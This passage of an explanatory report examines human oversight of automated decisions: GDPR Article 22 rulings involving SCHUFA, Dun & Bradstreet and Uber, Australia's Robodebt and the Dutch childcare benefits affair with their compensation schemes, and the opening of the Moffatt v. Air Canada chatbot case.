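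Employers can limit the length of shifts or the number of cases. Software can set aside the cases in which the system's decision is clearly sound so that the overseer can concentrate on the rest, but this works only if it doesn't also set aside the system's mistakes. Overseers should also be more likely to want to do the job well if they find it meaningful, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design.

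An employer can easily undermine the authority it formally gives an overseer. If she must file a report when she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, she may let through decisions she knows are wrong. Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An employer that wants real oversight has to accept slower work and some unnecessary overrides.

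All these measures cost money, and deployers often buy AI to save money. A system that needs a rested expert to think about each case for ten minutes may no longer be worth buying. The savings may have depended on leaving the risk with the people the system judges, so a lost sale isn't a failure of the rule.

### Whether a regulator can tell that an override is real

The simplest way to check compliance is with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor might check: the overseer has heard about automation bias, she has had training, and there is a stop button. Such a checklist takes little effort and would expose a deployer that had done nothing. But Uber could have met many of its requirements in Tempe, where Vasquez had three weeks of training and a working brake.

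Alternatively, researchers could test overseers on the job by watching them work with the system for a set period and measuring whether they notice errors and override the right outputs. This takes time and expertise that small companies often lack. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and they may go out of date when the provider updates the system or the overseer leaves. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by testing overseers when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer.

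Counting overrides would be a misleading way to measure human oversight. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 wrong. An overseer who carefully chooses 100 recommendations to override would have the same count as one who picks 100 at random.

| | Careful overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 20 | 90 |
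| Wrong decisions that remain | 40 | 180 |

The careful overseer and the random one both override 10% of the system's recommendations. The careful one removes more than half of the system's errors, while the random one nearly doubles them. A regulator can tell the two apart only by knowing which recommendations were wrong.

A hospital can check a radiologist's decisions against later scans, or slip old cases with known diagnoses into her work. Hiring decisions are much harder to check, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Fairness is harder still to check, because it has several definitions that a system can't always satisfy at once. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the same problem to make the rule on automation bias difficult to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied on a system too much, someone has to establish what she would have decided without the bias.

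A regulator can verify that an override is possible more easily than it can verify that the overseer is paying attention. It can press the stop button, ask who has permission to use it, count the cases each overseer handles in an hour, and look at what happened to people who disagreed with the system. These checks would catch many sham arrangements, including some that look adequate because the overseer has a training certificate, but they can't establish that an overseer with enough time and authority is paying attention.

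Technical standards should eventually make the duty more precise, but following them only creates a presumption that a company has complied. Sterz and colleagues note that in a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective in that case. The court may have little evidence, because a deployer can generally delete the system's logs after six months, and a rejected applicant may take longer than that to suspect that anything went wrong.

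## The right to have a person review an automated decision

If an overseer misses an AI system's mistake, the person it harms may still be able to have someone review the decision. In the European Union, this right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. The article covers any automated system that uses personal data to make important decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning.

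### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, splits this into three conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. An online loan refusal made by software without any human involvement meets all three. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

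A company may leave the decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

These three rights overlap but differ. A human could intervene just by confirming that the software ran properly. Stating a view lets the person affected by the decision add facts that the software didn't have. If they contest the decision, someone has to answer their claim that it was wrong. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to a general objection to the outcome, and that designers should build systems whose decisions people can challenge.

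If someone with real influence takes part before the decision, Article 22 and its three rights don't apply. If nobody does, and one of the exceptions applies, a person must be available afterwards. This gives companies a reason to include a person who does very little. European regulators anticipated this. Their guidelines, as summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), require the involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

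### A credit score that was itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

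The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that division of labour and held that producing a score is already a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency wouldn't owe OQ an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The referring German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one, because that law regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

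Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the disputed point was whether a score could be a decision. The answer rested on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling doesn't set a percentage for how often a low score must lead to refusal. It might not cover a bank whose staff often lend to people with low scores, but it probably would cover one whose staff say they use their own judgement and hardly ever do.

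The ruling means that having a reviewer at the bank may not be enough. If producing the score counts as the decision, the agency that produces it needs a reviewer too. The bank's reviewer may be able to approve a loan despite a low score, but she can't correct the score, and the next bank will receive the same one.

### What the company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

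An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new. A second court then appointed an expert, who said she needed the formula and the value the firm had given her for each factor, along with a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the formula and values.

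The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) instead requires the firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation satisfies this duty. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm could say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

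If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets.

The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. A reviewer who knows only the score can't answer CK's arguments either. But an explanation can be clear and still be false. CK could tell something was wrong because the firm described her credit as very good, yet its score had just led to her being denied a phone contract. Someone who receives a plausible but inaccurate explanation may never find out that it's wrong unless a regulator or a court checks it.

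### Two employees in Krakow

Four drivers lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud. Software had flagged them, and Uber said its risk team in Krakow then investigated each case. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by the law firm De Clercq.

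The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human role more closely in April 2023. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for other drivers whom the team had spoken to before making a temporary block permanent. It concluded that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), and that Uber had therefore broken Article 22.

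The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

A company that relies on human involvement therefore has to show what its reviewers did. Two reviewers aren't enough if both look only at the software's warning. An interview is better evidence because it can bring in facts the software lacked, but someone with no power to change the outcome could still conduct it.

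The court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the three drivers. According to Metikoš, this meant telling them which factors had counted and roughly how much. Uber didn't comply. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay fired drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

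### What a real review requires

The rulings don't contain a full standard for human review, but four requirements follow from them and from the purpose of contesting a decision.

First, the reviewer needs the data, an explanation of how the system used them, and the affected person's account. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's data were wrong, which nobody can check from the score alone.

The reviewer also needs to be independent of the first decision. Article 22 provides for intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the processing, so she may work for the company. But contesting a refusal has little point if she approved it or reports to the manager whose targets depend on it.

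The time available for each review is easy to measure. A reviewer who handles 160 appeals in an eight-hour day has, on average, three minutes for each. She might be able to read a letter in that time, but she can't telephone the applicant or check a document with another company.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to change the result. A reviewer who can only rerun the same model on the same data will get the same answer. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

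### One refused loan, from notice to reversal

Suppose Marta, a self-employed plumber, applies online for a €6,000 loan to replace her van. The bank's software rejects her application within seconds because a credit agency has given her a low score. The agency's records list a debt as unpaid, although she paid it off two years ago.

| Step | What should happen | Where the right can fail |
|---|---|---|
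| Notice | The bank tells Marta that software made the decision, and how it works | She gets a standard refusal and assumes that an employee considered her case |
| Explanation | The agency shows her its data and says she would have passed without the debt | The bank and the agency send her to each other, or the agency pleads trade secrecy |
| Contest | She sends proof of payment and asks for a person to review the refusal | She can't find out where to send it, or needs a van this week and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate |
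| Review | A bank employee reads the proof and checks it with the agency | The employee sees only the score, or has three minutes |
| Reversal | The agency corrects its records and the score, and the bank lends | The bank corrects its own file but the agency doesn't, so the next lender refuses her |
| Repair | Marta recovers what the mistake cost her | Her loss is too small to justify a lawsuit |

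Marta has a right to a review, but the bank may still refuse her the loan for a good reason. If the review is a sham, she can go to a regulator or a court, but that would take too long to save her business. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. CK won her first ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for a proper explanation in 2025.

### When a person makes the final decision

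If a loan officer genuinely weighs Marta's score against other facts, Article 22 no longer covers the bank's decision. The Amsterdam appeal court also held that the GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a human makes it, and points out that Austria's regulator had read the right more broadly in 2020. He adds that the Commission's draft of the AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation.

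The final version of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system in one of the Act's sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 exempts systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

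Article 86 closes much of the gap that worried Metikoš, since it applies even if a human made the final decision. But it doesn't give anyone a right to a review. Marta could learn that her score strongly influenced the loan officer's decision, and the officer could still refuse to reconsider it. The bank may also know too little about the system to explain it well. Until December 2027, providers of such systems don't have to supply the documentation that the AI Act requires.

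### Changes in Europe, Britain and Colorado

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state explicitly that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception much easier to use, because having loan officers would no longer be enough to disqualify a bank from relying on it.

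The proposal is not yet law. Member states agreed their position on the package on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the final wording.

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the member states' text would also let companies treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests only to cause harm. This could affect people who want to contest decisions. Groups of workers have used such requests to find out how an algorithm treats them, and a company might call a coordinated campaign abusive.

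Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make most automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must still tell people about a significant decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In Britain, Marta would still have these rights after the refusal, but she would lose most of the protection against software making the decision in the first place.

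Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, was broader than Article 22 in one respect. It gave people a right to appeal a harmful decision on matters such as loans, jobs or housing if AI was a substantial factor, even if a human was also involved. But the appeal had to include human review only where this was "technically feasible", which gave companies an incentive to design systems that made such review infeasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act before anyone could use the right.

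### Whether individual reviews achieve much

Few people use such rights, partly because many don't know they have them. In a 2026 Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents were unaware of the right to human intervention. *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that by the time Uber's drivers went to court, their union had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 of drivers who said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Only four drivers were claimants in the appeal over deactivations. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that a company's decisions are sound.

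Better notices and a simple form would help, but people with little money or time will probably always appeal less. Still, one persistent claimant can help people who don't appeal. CK's dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and because of her case, credit agencies across the EU now have to explain their automated assessments.

Reviewers may also defer to the software, because automation bias affects them as it does overseers. But an overseer has to find a rare mistake among hundreds of routine cases, while a reviewer starts with a claim that a particular decision is wrong, often with evidence such as Marta's proof of payment. The claim and evidence make it easier to reject the software's decision when the mistake is factual. They help much less when the complaint is that the software gave a true fact too much weight, because the reviewer then has to judge the model itself.

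The most serious objection is that a reviewer who reverses one refusal leaves the same fault in place for everyone who didn't appeal. Some decisions are also too small to contest one at a time. No Uber driver, for example, is going to ask for a human review after every trip. In 2026 a foundation called WIE International brought a collective action in the Netherlands over the software that assigns Uber rides and sets drivers' pay for each one, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

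Regulators can act against a whole system, because Article 22 is a prohibition as well as an individual right. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically suspending drivers it suspected of fraud, and automatically suspending or permanently removing drivers with low ratings. The case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

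Uber has appealed. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Even if the fine stands, it will not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

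Collective cases are slow too. The Dutch authority imposed its fine in 2026, four years after the conduct had ended. Companies could find such faults much sooner if reviewers had to report recurring errors to someone with the power to halt the system and look for other people it has harmed. Otherwise a bank could apologise to Marta, give her the loan, and keep refusing other customers over debts they have already paid.

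## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair: undoing harm to many people at once

Australia's welfare agency treated people much as Marta's bank did. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it billed hundreds of thousands of people for supposed overpayments, using a method that the law did not allow. When a tribunal cancelled one person's debt, the agency corrected that account and kept using the method on everyone else. Robodebt used a simple automated rule that compared two sets of records and did not learn from data, so nobody had to inspect an opaque model to see what was wrong. Even so, the government took four years to stop it and is still paying compensation. The Netherlands is also still compensating parents whom its tax authority wrongly treated as benefit cheats.

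### How averaging produced a debt

In Australia, the benefit that a person on a low income receives depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had reported, which could be a single total for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how Robodebt turned that total into a debt:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from the tax office's records.
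2. It spread the total evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It compared this average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If they failed to show this, it treated the average as their real income and demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose Dean, a casual warehouse worker, gets no shifts from July to December and claims a benefit. From January to June he earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. His employer reports only that he earned A$26,000 in the financial year, which in Australia begins in July. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

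| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's real earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| His earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due if the average were right | A$75 | None claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | A$425 | None |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,525, and a 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,077.50. Dean reported his income correctly and owes nothing. If his employer had given the dates he worked, the same calculation would have found no debt.

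Cases like Dean's were predictable. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for many people without standard full-time hours. It is especially inaccurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### The checks that Human Services removed

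That inquiry was a Royal Commission, which can summon witnesses and demand documents. According to its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only led to a manual review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still didn't agree, required the employer to provide more precise pay details.

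Robodebt removed most of this work. The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and its expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters and told officers to direct people to the website. After launching the full online system in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week.

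The recipient now had to disprove the debt. This could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses, and in trials in 2015 only about 40% of people had made contact. The department averaged the income of those who didn't reply. Some people who did reply got a debt because they truthfully confirmed their annual pay, which the system then averaged. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

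In effect, the department gave itself a rebuttable presumption that the average was right. Hilbert proposes a presumption to help victims who can't get a company's evidence. The department's presumption helped the government, which had the legal power to get pay records from employers, against people who often had no way to find their own.

### Why four years of objections didn't stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers learned in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

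The harm became public around Christmas 2016, when newspapers reported on a young man's suicide and on people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix technical problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but told him, falsely, that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report against anyone who questioned the scheme.

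Successful individual appeals changed very little. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services disagreed but did not refer the rulings for appeal, which might have produced a higher ruling on the method itself. It complied with the tribunal's direction in each case but kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that the law did not permit averaging, but the government neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

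Two Federal Court cases ended the practice in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged pay could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. On November 19 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. Before these cases, the department had been able to deal with challengers one at a time, and no court had ruled on the method.

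### The refunds and the two settlements

Recipients started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim of unjust enrichment, which means keeping money one has no right to. The government then agreed to refund all repayments of debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel what people still owed on them. According to the commission's overview, the government returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, gives slightly different figures and estimates that about 433,000 people had received such debts.

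The refund depended on how the department had calculated the debt, so nobody had to establish whether a particular person had really been overpaid. Some people who had been overpaid also got refunds. That seems acceptable, because checking each file would have required the work that the department had cut. The Royal Commission also doubted that many of the real overpayments justified disrupting people's lives years later.

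But a refund doesn't compensate anyone for going without the money. Felicity de Somerville told Michael West Media that the government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (*‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, 2026). In June 2021, the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement, which provided A$112 million for interest and legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

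Evidence from the Royal Commission then strengthened the recipients' case, and their lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed the settlement in 2024. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, so the average payment should be around A$3,800.

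According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, class members can take a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or ask for an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission gave the public an explanation that years of complaints and lawsuits had not produced. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, and in July 2023 it reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

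That commission at first declined to investigate, partly because others had already examined the same matters. It reversed the decision after its inspector found that its head should have stepped aside because of a conflict of interest, according to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*. In March 2026, the commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development while social services minister and later became prime minister.

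Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts can't use key admissions made during its investigation. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions may therefore explain more of what happened but make it harder to punish those responsible. De Somerville called the outcome "grossly disappointing". The government published the sealed chapter in 2026, after all the investigations the chapter had recommended were over, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

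The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended changes to how the government automates decisions. It called for a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear route to a review, and departments would explain their automated systems in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body with power to audit such systems. Services Australia notes that in November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

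It has since carried out those on preparing budget proposals and answering the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Progress on automation appears slower. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

### How the Dutch recoveries ruined families

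The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. To choose which to check, it used a model that, unlike Robodebt, learned from earlier cases. The model gave applications a risk score, and a parent could score higher for not having Dutch nationality. Officials then investigated high-scoring applications.

Most of the damage came from what happened next. For years, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit because a parent had failed to account for a small part of the childcare costs. The finance ministry's letter to parliament of July 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists five kinds of conduct that assessors now look for when deciding whether the authority was biased against a parent:

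- It stopped the benefit without assessing the parent's own case.
- It demanded too many documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It noticed that information was missing and didn't ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Under these recovery practices, a high risk score could ruin a family, whereas under a milder rule it might have meant little more than an annoying check. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It also deducted her debts from her rent and healthcare benefits. In 2017, a seizure of her wages left her with €1,359 a month from gross pay of about €3,718. She told the court that she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute.

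Robodebt removed officials from most decisions. In the Dutch affair, officials handled the cases, but because of the rules and habits they followed, their involvement did little to help parents. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, soon after a parliamentary inquiry condemned it, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election.

### The Dutch repair scheme

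Australia could find its victims by looking for debts calculated by averaging income, but the Dutch authority could not tell from its records whom it had treated unfairly, so parents had to come forward. About 69,500 had done so by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Each parent's case then went through a first check, a full assessment or both. Parents found to be victims received at least €30,000, however much they had lost.

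The agency had finished nearly all the assessments by the end of 2025. The government said that about 60% of the recognised victims had received exactly €30,000 and the rest more, in answers the Dutch Senate published in March (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The average payment was about €40,400 and the total more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

People with greater losses can claim more. A committee used to assess these claims individually, but at that pace it would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to finish. Courts could order the state to pay penalties for late decisions, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. By then the government had moved to two simpler routes with a single scale of lump sums, on the advice of a commission led by Van Dam (letter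 in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, 2026).

One route is a website, MijnHerstel, where parents select the kinds of damage they suffered and can get an offer within a month. The other is a foundation, SGH, which listens to each parent's story first and takes about three months. Four out of five parents choose the foundation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Their preference for the slower route suggests that many want to be heard as well as paid. The foundation closes about 300 cases a month and would need to close at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. By October, Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported that the government was likely to miss that target.

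In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and help for real victims came later as a result, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If that figure is right, the mistaken €30,000 payments total at least €600 million.

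The ministry calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. Much of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority had stopped because they supposedly hadn't answered its letters. If the authority couldn't prove it had written to a parent, this could count in the parent's favour. Mailing records might now show it did send a letter, but the ministry points out that they don't show whether or how the parent replied. Settling the matter would mean assessing everyone again, which the ministry refuses to do because of the delay and distress it would cause. The ministry also won't reclaim any money.

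### Paying everyone or assessing each case

| | Speed | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | Promised six months after the government gave up averaging | Returned what each person had paid, including to some who had been overpaid | A$746 million refunded, A$1.751 billion written off |
| New Robodebt settlement | Fixed payments from October 2026, individually assessed ones from mid-2028 | Individual assessment should follow each person's harm more closely | A$475 million, and up to A$60 million to run it |
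| Dutch minimum payment | Two years from the application deadline to the last assessments | The same €30,000 for large and small losses; perhaps 20,000 mistakes | Over €1.7 billion, including higher awards |
| Dutch claims for further damage | Ten to twenty more years under the old procedure | Closest to the real loss, if the parent can document it | Heavy use of assessors' time |

The agency can refund people quickly because it already knows how much it took, but finding out who lost a home or a job because of the debt takes time, even with efficient staff. A sensible order would be to refund everyone first, then offer fixed sums for common kinds of harm, and reserve individual assessment for people with unusually large losses.

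The Dutch now do something similar, calculating compensation individually for parents whose losses the lump sums don't cover. But those parents have to show it is plausible that the benefit recoveries caused their loss, which puts part of the burden of proof back on them. Fixed sums can also be too low. The three children of the mother who lost her home twice had received €6,000 or €8,000 each. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held that the state must compensate them for their own losses too, although it called the case exceptional.

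Besides costing money, generous rules can lengthen the queue for real victims, because a parent whom the ministry recognised by mistake can also claim for further damage. If NRC is right, stricter checks at the start might have made the later stages faster.

### Halting, finding and repaying

Repairing harm on this scale first requires somebody with the authority to halt the system. The tribunal could cancel a debt but couldn't stop the income averaging, and those who could stop it had already promised its savings in the budget. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, bring tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues to senior officials, and that it normally suspend collection while somebody disputes a debt. Neither measure would stop a department that was determined to continue, so an outside body would also need the power to order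 a halt.

Stopping a harmful scheme early matters because some harm can't be undone. Since 2005, Dutch courts have removed more than 3,500 children from families that were in financial trouble because of wrongful fraud accusations and benefit recoveries. An estimated 5% have returned, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. One girl, Nora, went to a foster family at three months old and came home after 11 years and 9 months.

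The agency must also be able to find everyone it harmed. Robodebt's records were good enough for this because they showed which debts were based on income averaging. When an agency automates decisions, it should record for each one which rule or model it used, what data went in, whether it contacted the person and what they replied. The Dutch authority couldn't reconstruct this years later, so it had to choose between doubting honest parents and paying some who had no claim.

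Finally, people should get their money back without having to ask for it. Robodebt raised debts against people who didn't answer a letter. The agency sent notices about the new settlement in November 2025, and people who didn't register by the final deadline of May 15, 2026 will receive nothing from it. Claims for unusual losses need information from the victim, but the government could have offered a basic payment to everyone on its refund list.

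## Companies that blamed their chatbots, and how fault law answers them

In the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals, the state demanded the money in its own name, so nobody had to ask whose decision it was. Companies have sometimes tried to deny responsibility for what their AI systems tell people. A Canadian tribunal and a German court rejected this argument, and California has banned one version of it. But a company that loses the argument can still claim that it took reasonable care, that something else caused the harm or that somebody else should share the cost. In July 2026 a group of English lawyers set out how existing law would deal with those claims.

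### A bereavement fare that the airline didn't offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after the journey. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and didn't get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

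Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal without a lawyer. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". (The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers' description of the argument, though people often attribute it to the airline.) He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

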